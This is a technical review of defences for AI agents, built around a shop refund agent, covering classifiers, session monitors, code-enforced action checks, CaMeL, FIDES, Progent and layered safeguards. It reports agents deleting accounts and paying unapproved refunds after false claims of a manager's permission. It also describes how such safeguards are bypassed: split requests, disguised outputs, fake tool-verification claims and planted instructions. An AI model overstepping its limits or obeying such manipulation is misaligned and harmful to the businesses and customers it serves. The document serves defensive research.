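People have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers much more, but these cover a narrower danger, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. It allows high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model without refusal training to write requests and replies of both kinds. They then translated and paraphrased these, added known jailbreaking techniques, including multi-turn ones, and mixed in other harmless text.

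They trained one classifier on this data to read the user's input and another to read the output as the model wrote it, so the second could stop a reply partway through.

The company invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, while refusing an extra 0.38% of real traffic and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation did find one universal jailbreak.

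Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier wasn't given. They therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues about encrypted outputs doesn't cover this kind of filter.

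Because the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, the final system first screens all traffic with a cheaper probe on the model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe can tolerate many false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

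| System | Serious weaknesses found | Compute cost, relative to the first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the first design as retested in the new paper.

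The evidence for better security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, when they would have expected about four if it were no stronger than the first design, so the difference could be luck. Testers attacked the final system for 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

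The shop could copy the use of a low-compute check followed by a better one. The constitution would help the shop less, because a false story about a broken kettle contains no restricted content.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence, are a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks and much more computing power to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

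Two defences that relied on extra instructions in the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but they let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors placed around the model failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

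None of the 12 was a session-level monitor, so these results don't show that Conf-Guard or THRD would fail. But the attacks used to test those two weren't designed to beat them. The researchers scored attack conversations that already existed, so the attackers couldn't react to Conf-Guard. *THRD* acknowledges that attacks optimised against its prompts or scoring might do better. The low attack success rates for both defences are therefore best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

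Defenders have some good replies. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are cheap to add and block unsophisticated attacks. Such attacks seem to be common, judging by the logs that criminals left exposed. The researchers also tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. Someone who wants a £40 refund is unlikely to spend days of computing time on it. Some of the attacks also used the detector's confidence score, which a company can keep private.

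An attacker also has to test against the live system, which leaves traces. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers but needed about 660,000 queries, which triggered so many flags that many real systems would have banned the account. A safeguard that deletes its records after each session could not use this evidence.

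### Linking sessions

The monitor built by Brown and colleagues groups requests by their content. An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each existing group. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. When the highest suspicion scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

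The monitor compares each request with group averages, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, and uses the language model for only a few cases. About 99% of traffic therefore had almost no extra delay. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, but this advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased.

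Brown and colleagues also gave testers full access to the monitor for two months and used the results to improve it, a tougher test than Conf-Guard or THRD has had. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar messages on several accounts. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that grouping similar queries won't stop attackers who keep refining their attempts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes retrieving earlier queries that share an underlying aim, even if their wording differs.

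No such monitor can always detect an attack split across accounts. If three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a dangerous tool, they may belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The provider's records could be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and examine what a defender can still do.

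If attackers can't retry, a monitor can block more attacks by being stricter with new accounts, provided honest users mostly make such requests from established ones. If honest users also make them from new accounts, the monitor can block more attacks only by blocking more honest users too. Once attackers can retry and learn from each refusal, this approach fails even when honest users mostly use established accounts. In simulations on 91 tasks, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, and one that learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time. None of the ten monitoring policies tested stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of other traffic.

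Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need more than the requests themselves, such as reliable identities or a barrier to opening new accounts. The shop already has both for refunds, because a new account can't get a refund without an order.

Linking sessions soon enough to prevent harm is also difficult. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on attempts to copy a model through its answers, says that existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only in hindsight, and that real-time detection is hard because attackers use many accounts in different places.

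### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, and a monitor flags 95% of hostile sessions and 1% of honest ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be real attacks. At the 5% false alarm rate used to compare safeguards in the Conf-Guard tests, that share would fall to about 0.2%.

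Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even if the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate caught all 100, they would make up less than 1% of its flags. For half the flags to be attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.01%. None of Conf-Guard's test sets has more than 208 harmless conversations, which is far too few to show that a monitor's rate is that low.

If the shop ended every flagged session, it would turn away about 105 honest customers for each attack it stopped. That might be acceptable for preventing help with a chemical weapon, but not for preventing a £40 refund. Having staff review the flags instead would be kinder to customers, but at three minutes each, the 10,094 flags would take about 500 hours.

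A second automated check could reduce the work. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 90 attacks and 100 honest sessions would still be flagged, so nearly half the flags would be correct. But two models that read the same convincing story will often make the same mistake, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

The shop could also run the monitor only when the agent is about to pay a refund. If 1 session in 50 reaches that point, including all the hostile ones, attacks make up 1 in 200 of the sessions the monitor checks. With the same error rates, about a third of the flagged sessions would be real attacks. The software could hold the refund for review and let the conversation continue, so a false alarm would delay an honest customer's refund without ending their session.

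For sessions without a refund, the shop could record each flag on the customer's account and review only accounts with several. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer with three sessions would have about a 0.03% chance of getting two or more flags. The real figure would be higher, because a customer whose writing style triggers one false alarm is more likely to trigger another.

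## Tests of action checks enforced outside the model

A monitor that reads conversations has to infer whether a customer is honest, so it will sometimes turn away honest customers. A deterministic action check on a refund can instead compare most of the relevant facts with the shop's records.

### A refund check, step by step

Suppose a customer logged in to account 118 reports a broken kettle, and the model requests a refund of £40 on order 5012. The code makes five checks before the refund tool runs.

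| Item | Where the code gets it | Test | This refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The login | The login is still valid | Account 118 |
| Action | The name of the requested tool | Customers may request refunds | Refund |
| Resource | The order number in the call, which the code looks up | This account placed the order | Account 118 placed order 5012 |
| Amount | The amount in the call and the order record | It is no more than the price minus earlier refunds | £40 requested, £40 available |
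| Recipient | The payment record | It is the card that paid for the order | Original card |

The code then refuses the call if a test fails or a record is missing. If every test passes but the amount is above £200, it holds the call for a member of staff. Otherwise it pays, as it would here.

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The refund tool has no argument for the user or the recipient, so the model can't fill them in wrongly. None of the five tests uses anything the customer wrote, so they aren't affected if a customer claims to be the manager or says that a colleague has approved the refund. If such a claim is true, there should be a record that the code can look up.

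When several people can write to the same agent, one login for the whole session isn't enough. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) authenticates the human sender of every message. This blocked impersonation attempts that a policy covering only actions had let through. Someone with a stolen password would still pass authentication, but in the shop the refund would go to the original card.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a general version of this check called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. The code refuses a call if the passport is inactive, doesn't list the action, or has no policy for it. Otherwise, it tests the policy's rules one by one. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with most tool calls. The paper's example refund policy tests the amount, currency and reason code,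 but not who placed the order or where the money goes, so a shop that copied it would have to add those two checks.

### Binding an approval to one refund

Suppose a staff member approves a £250 refund on order 6120, to the card that paid for it. If the software records only that account 118 has an approved refund, the customer could persuade the model to use the approval for something else. Without the order number, the approval would also cover a different purchase. Without the amount, it could cover £900, and without the recipient, it could allow a refund to another card. If the record doesn't specify the action, the approval might even authorise a change of address.

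The code should therefore store the user, action, order, amount and recipient with the approval, and compare all five with the call just before the tool runs. A request for even £1 more would then need a new approval. The flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit came partly from omitting this comparison. The code should also mark the approval as used when the refund goes through, and let it expire after a while.

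*NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. In its retail test, 40 forbidden calls got past the checks, and 14 of them broke the rule that the customer must confirm a change. Nine of the 14 used the tool for changing a customer's address, which the confirmation check didn't cover. Another four came after such a change and reused the same confirmation to change the address on a pending order. Because the check hadn't covered the first change, it had no record that the confirmation had already been used.

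### APort Vault

The largest test of an action check, reported in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Uchibeke's company, APort, ran the contest between March and August 2026 with a $6,500 prize pool, and participants tried to talk a banking agent into forbidden transfers. In one version of the test, a simulated bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested. In the other, code first compared the transfer with a policy.

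The contest had five levels. The first allowed payments to anyone and the fifth allowed no payments, so the main comparison uses the middle three. These allowed one to three recipients and had limits of $500 to $2,500 per payment.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
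| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The two columns don't contain exactly the same attacks because some runs were never completed. But the result was similar across 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model and attack. There were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. The check refused only 187 of 25,640 transfer calls, including 148 to forbidden recipients.

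The failure rate could be above zero even though no failures were observed. Several runs could come from the same contest session, so Uchibeke based the main estimate on the 790 sessions. If each session had probability p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^790. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/790, which gives an upper bound of 0.38% per session.

Code that compares a recipient with a list should be right every time, so the result is less surprising than the number of runs makes it seem. The experiment mainly confirms that the code worked and that permitted payments still went through. It is still much better evidence than the contest result Uchibeke reported in March. In that contest, attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a policy that allowed any recipient and in none of 879 attempts under one that allowed no payments, so the rates largely follow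 from the policies.

The models were also fairly safe by themselves. They paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 never did.

Uchibeke replayed the attacks with only the attacker's final message, and again with all of the attacker's messages in order. Without the check, the final messages produced 10 forbidden payments and the full conversations produced 130. Almost all of the increase came from one family of attacks, in which the attacker falsely reported that a tool had already verified the recipient. That family produced 1 forbidden payment with the final message alone and 111 with the full conversation. All other attacks combined went from 9 to 19, in more than 36,000 runs of each type of replay.

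The false reports worked on seven of the 14 models. They never worked with the check in place, because the code compared the actual recipient with the list, regardless of any claims about verification in the conversation.

The replayed messages were fixed, so extra turns might help more in a real attack. The fixed messages could also help explain why no attack at these levels worked on more than five models.

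The study has several other limits. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, and designed, ran and analysed the test. To reduce the risk of bias, Uchibeke released the data and counted payments from the executed tool calls instead of using a judge. The 140 failures came from only 24 contest sessions, and two sessions produced half of them, so a different group of participants could easily have produced a very different rate for the models alone. At Level 4, the tested check required a code that the published version doesn't enforce.

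The test also included no legitimate customers, so it can't measure the false alarm rate. A policy with one permitted recipient is easy to enforce, but most bank customers want to pay more than one person.

### Tools that depend on the agent's role

The shop's support agent doesn't need a tool for deleting accounts, even if a check guards it well. Leaving the tool out follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a user or program only the permissions its task requires.

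In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Stettler, Girardet and colleagues tested a system that restricts which tools an agent can use. They work for Skilder, which sells the system. The agent starts with a short list of roles, such as first-line support, and must load a role before it can use that role's tools. A server refuses any other tool call. The session's permissions determine which roles the agent can load, so a customer can't get a support agent to load the administrator role.

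In one test, the user made a normal support request, then claimed to have a manager's permission to delete some accounts. Agents with every tool available carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials. Splitting the tools among specialist agents reduced this to 3, and restricting tools by role, as Skilder does, reduced it to 0. Removing the administrator agent from the team of specialists worked just as well, so the benefit came from withholding the tools rather than from Skilder's particular design.

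Another test resembled the shop's refund rule. A customer demanded $1,200, which was above the support role's $500 limit, and the agent was supposed to refer the request to staff without paying anything. With every tool available and no limit in code, the agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder, none paid more than $500, but only one trial tested the limit, because no model tried to exceed it in the others. In nine trials, the agent paid $500 even though the customer hadn't agreed to a partial refund, so the limit reduced the cost of these mistakes but didn't prevent them.

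Stettler and colleagues also tested a rule that the agent had to offer an extension and then a service credit before it could pay a refund. With only written guidance, agents paid too early in 9 of 30 trials with every tool available and in 5 of 30 with role-scoped tools. Code that tracked the steps reduced both figures to zero.

Agents did worse on four ordinary support tasks when they had to load roles. They succeeded in 229 of 240 trials with every tool available, compared with 198 with Skilder. Most of the gap came from two weaker models that struggled to load the right role. With a catalogue of 225 tools, however, a single customer lookup used about 9,000 tokens with Skilder and 51,000 without it. All the safety results come from a simulation of Skilder's authorisation layer with invented customer data.

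### CaMeL

The refund check works because the shop has a record of each order. Rules are harder to write for an agent that handles emails and documents, because the right action depends on the task and anyone may have planted instructions in the text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to email the manager a summary of today's complaints, and one complaint contains hidden instructions to send the customer list to a stranger. In CaMeL, a planning model receives only the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that reads the complaints, has a second model with no tools summarise them, and emails the summary to the manager. The hidden instructions might distort the summary, but they can't add another email because the program is already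 fixed.

A software interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code uses these records to allow or deny the call. This check matters if, for example, the program takes the manager's address from a document that an attacker has edited.

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new action. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. In the shop, a triage agent might copy text from a complaint into its message to the refund agent. The refund agent's planning model would then treat the complaint as part of a trusted request. The researchers carried out a successful attack of this kind even though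 each agent used CaMeL.

Multi-CaMeL, a successor to CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. Its interpreter does not run any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a benchmark with planted instructions, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without either defence, so a stronger test would use attacks designed to defeat multi-CaMeL.

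CaMeL's biggest drawback is that agents using it complete fewer tasks, because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't read. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies on individual tool calls, so these figures don't include the effect of any legitimate calls those policies would block.

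*Kairos* (2026) compares several defences with the policies turned on. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which planted instructions try to divert the agent. These are the results for one of the three agents tested:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
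| CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% | 70.2% |
| Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% | 76.5% |

Kairos, a newer system that enforces rules at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, lost much less usefulness than CaMeL but had a slightly higher attack success rate. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that its own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks, while CaMeL completed 29. Each comparison comes from the people who built the newer system.

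Some of CaMeL's apparent security may come from agents that stop working. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that many CaMeL runs resisted the attack but didn't complete the user's task. Of 5,581 such runs, 4,706 made at most two tool calls. All of these runs used the same model, and a model that writes better programs might complete more tasks.

### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model keep choosing actions as it goes. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people on both lists may read it.

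For example, customer A's address might have the readers A and staff, while customer B's has B and staff. A message that uses both addresses may go only to staff. FIDES applies two rules before a tool call:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data.
- Everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

In an ordinary agent, reading one untrusted email would make everything that followed untrusted, so the first rule would block most further work. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results outside the planning model's context and gives the model a name for each one. The model can pass an email on by name without reading it. If the task requires information from the email, a separate model without tools can extract it.

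The guarantee covers direct copying of confidential data, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the agent contacts a fraud team only when a customer's record contains a warning, anyone who can observe the contact learns that the record contains one.

With GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its rules, and never against FIDES with them. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES with its rules, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded they weren't real violations. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over four environments, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent without rules and 42% for one with the same rules. A better model reduced the loss. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

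FIDES can also use much more computation. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and the FIDES version 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version reran the planner with the full history at every step, while the CaMeL version planned only once.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each task. Its rules allow or forbid a tool with particular arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, an agent summarising complaints for the manager might be allowed to read the complaints folder and to send email only to the manager's address. Progent is easier to add to existing agents than CaMeL, because the developer only has to put a check between the agent and its tools.

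Writing rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request. It can propose changes as the agent gets more information. A separate program checks whether the new rules allow any call the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. Planted text may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't give the agent new permissions without that approval.

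On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and had little effect on completed tasks. On a second benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules, so the low rates mainly reflect how well the model wrote the rules rather than the guarantee. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions.

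### When the customer is the attacker

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume that the user can be trusted. This makes sense for a personal assistant, but the shop's user is a customer who may be lying. CaMeL's planning model could write a program that refunds a stranger's order at the customer's request, and Progent's model could write a rule that allows the refund. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of CaMeL's main gaps.

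The shop could label customers' messages as untrusted, but then the agent couldn't do much for them. It would be better to use these designs against instructions hidden in supplier emails and product descriptions, and to keep the refund check for everyone. The low attack success rates on AgentDojo are very little evidence of how the designs would handle a customer who spends ten turns arguing for a refund.

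### Permitted actions that still cause harm

An action check can't stop an action its rules allow. In APort Vault, more than 25,000 runs with the check ended in a payment to a permitted recipient. Each payment followed an attack, but nobody assessed whether the person asking was entitled to it. The unwanted $500 refunds in the Skilder test were also within the limit.

Tracking where data came from doesn't fully solve this, because a trusted source can be wrong. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) criticises CaMeL and FIDES on this point, and also for always refusing when a decisive value comes from an untrusted source. It proposes accepting such a value when enough independent sources support it. For the broken kettle, a photo and a written description would count as one source, because the customer controls both. A damage report from the courier would be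 a second. This could help with expensive items, but few customers will have a courier's report for a £40 kettle.

### Cumulative limits

A series of permitted calls can also add up to a forbidden result, as in the STAC attacks. Uchibeke acknowledges that the passport checks each call separately, so someone could split a large transfer into several small ones. A draft of the next version keeps running totals over a sliding window, such as the past 30 days.

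The rule itself is simple. If L is the limit, the code allows a new refund only if

new refund + all refunds in the past 30 days ≤ L.

A sliding window works better than a calendar month, which would let someone take the full amount on 31 March and again on 1 April.

The draft totals refunds for each agent, but one support agent may serve every customer in the shop. A limit on that agent's total would either be too high to stop a single attacker or let the attacker use up everyone else's allowance. The shop should keep separate totals for each order, customer and receiving card. If a legitimate refund would exceed a limit, the code can hold it for staff.

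Two sessions could request the same £40 refund at the same moment, and both would find that nobody had refunded the order yet. The code therefore has to check the total and reserve the money in a single database operation.

Totals don't help when the calls are of different kinds. A thief with a stolen password might change the delivery address and then report a missing parcel to get a replacement. The shop could block replacements for a few days after an address change, or require a new identity check first. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal way to write rules about the order of events, but a developer still has to think of each dangerous sequence.

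### Rules that are wrong or missing

A check enforced in code blocks only what its rules forbid. At the first level of APort Vault, the policy allowed any recipient, and payments went through in 1,904 runs with the check in place. In *NOMOS*, 21 of the 40 forbidden calls in the retail test broke one of two clauses that the rules had left out. One of those clauses specified where a refund should go.

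*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent, whose guarantees depend on complete and correct rules that people may find hard to write. Blocking everything that no rule allows helps if the developer forgets a whole tool, but not if they allow the refund tool and forget to restrict the recipient.

The shop can test its rules without a language model. A developer can start with a valid refund, change the user, order, amount or recipient one at a time, and confirm that the code refuses each altered call. They can also run old refunds through new rules to find honest customers the rules would have blocked. Well-written rules don't have to make an agent less useful. The checks in *NOMOS* improved task success for the airline agent, and the small decreases for the retail agent were not statistically significant.

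### Disclosure in ordinary replies

An agent can reveal a stranger's address by writing it in a reply, without making a tool call. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that affect only the agent's text. FIDES, too, normally checks its rules before tool calls, and it treats replies to the user as harmless, although a developer can change this.

For the shop, the code should treat every reply as a message to a particular recipient and check whether that person is on the data's list of permitted readers. Unlike a personal-data filter, this check doesn't depend on recognising the address. If the planning model has read a record that only staff may see, then only staff may see what it writes next, even if it rephrases or encodes the contents.

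The restriction would also block harmless replies. After reading one staff-only note, the agent couldn't tell the customer that their parcel had arrived. FIDES can avoid this by keeping the note out of the planning model's context and letting a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about it. A developer may decide to release such answers because each contains little information. Several answers together can reveal much more, so the code would also need to limit how many it releases about the same record.

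## Combining the layers: guidance, human approval and shared failures

The shop's refund check can't verify whether a kettle is broken, and a check on who receives a reply doesn't stop a wrongful refund. The shop therefore needs several safeguards, and it has to know which attacks each one doesn't stop and the others must.

### The support agent, layer by layer

One possible design has seven layers.

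| Layer | What it stops | What it passes on | If it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tools and little data | Requests for tools or records the agent can't reach | Misuse of the tools and data it does have | A field left in by mistake is exposed in every session |
| The model's own refusals | Crude or openly dishonest requests | Plausible lies | The later layers still apply |
| Refund check in code | Refunds on other people's orders, above the price or to a new card | Lies about the customer's own order | The code pays nothing until the records load |
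| Session monitor, run before a refund | Stories that change after each refusal | A consistent lie | The refund goes to staff |
| Staff approval above £200 | Implausible claims for large amounts | Convincing lies, and anything a tired reviewer lets through | The refund waits, and a second person gets the request |
| Recipient check and personal-data filter on replies | Card numbers, and records the customer may not see | Details that someone can infer from permitted answers | The customer gets a fixed message |
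| Limits, logs and recovery | Repeated losses | The first loss | Staff switch off the refund tool |

Few of the seven layers apply to any one attack. Someone who wants a refund on a stranger's order has to get past the refund check, which nothing in the conversation can influence. A customer who lies to get a refund on their own £40 kettle always passes that check, and the amount is too small to need staff approval. Only the model and the monitor might stop the payment, and both have to judge the same story.

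Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the refund check, the monitor and the recipient check all treat the thief as the customer. If the agent has a tool that edits orders, an attacker might use it to change the records that the refund check relies on.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual argument for layers, which is that their miss rates multiply. This is true only if the layers fail independently. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%. But if 8% of attacks get past both, the second layer stops only a fifth of the attacks that get past the first.

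For miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. In the example, ρ = 0 gives 1% and ρ = 0.78 gives 8%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on agents' actions. It tested a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Using judges from different companies didn't reliably help.

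This is a good reason to combine code with a model before adding a second model. But Yang found only that the rules and judges had no detectable overlap, which doesn't prove that they are independent. On another team's collection of risky commands, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between none and complete. No attacker adapted to the checks, but someone who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matched.

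A layer whose failures are independent of the other layers' can still miss many actions. On unfamiliar cases, mostly about cloud systems, Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The shop should evaluate a new layer by what it catches that the others don't. The shop's refund check differs from Yang's rules because it compares a call with records instead of looking for dangerous text.

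Yang's results also depended on whether actions that a judge sent to a person counted as caught. One judge missed 1.4% if they did and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is right only if the person then makes the correct decision.

A stack of safeguards can fail more often under adaptive attack than tests of its parts suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and now old model, first separately and then together. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through attacks on 57% of harmful requests. The expected figure was 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

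The strongest safeguard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, reduced the attack success rate to 3% by itself. All seven safeguards together reduced it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With a different attack method, the strongest safeguard let through 19% of attacks.

The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with the 60 expected from testing each safeguard separately. It refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, because some safeguards changed the text or model behaviour that others then judged. These prompts were harmless counterparts of harmful ones, so the rate would be lower for ordinary customers. Safeguards could still interfere with each other in the shop, for example if a filter masked an order number that the refund check needed.

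Software faults can have the same effect. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that when four defences for an agent's memory were wrapped around one another, one lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The crash revealed the fault, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. A developer should test the assembled agent with both attacks and honest requests, then switch off each layer in turn to find out what the others catch.

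### Which actions a person should approve

Human approval is most useful when the harm would be serious and code can't determine the answer. For the shop, these cases include large refunds, exceptions to the policy and claims that conflict with what the customer said earlier. A person shouldn't normally review a request to refund someone else's order, because the code can refuse it and a reviewer could be talked into allowing it.

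Suppose 200 customers a day request a refund, and 20 of them ask for more than £200. At three minutes each, reviewing all 200 requests would take ten hours, while reviewing only those 20 would take one. A reviewer with the shorter list also has less reason to approve requests without reading them.

The reviewer needs an accurate account of what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file-access problems. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. Many prompts showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

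Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested a remedy in which code builds the approval card from the actual tool call, and the agent's explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted. With 15 language models as approvers, the share of attacks caught rose from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment had no human approvers, so it is evidence that the card contains the necessary information but doesn't show whether a busy person would read it.

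For a refund, the card could list the order, amount, recipient and earlier refunds, followed by each explanation the customer has given. If the reviewer saw only the agent's summary, a lie that had convinced the agent would probably convince the reviewer too.

### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on how people handle repeated approvals comes from coding agents. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few larger decisions.

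To test this directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in a test environment where their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. Still, refusals fell within sessions, as would be expected from approval fatigue.

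Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and missed 116. The testers blocked 6 of those 116, so adding human approval would have reduced the misses only to 110. This is slightly more than the roughly 100 expected if the reviewer's and testers' errors had been independent. Human approval would have added little mainly because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

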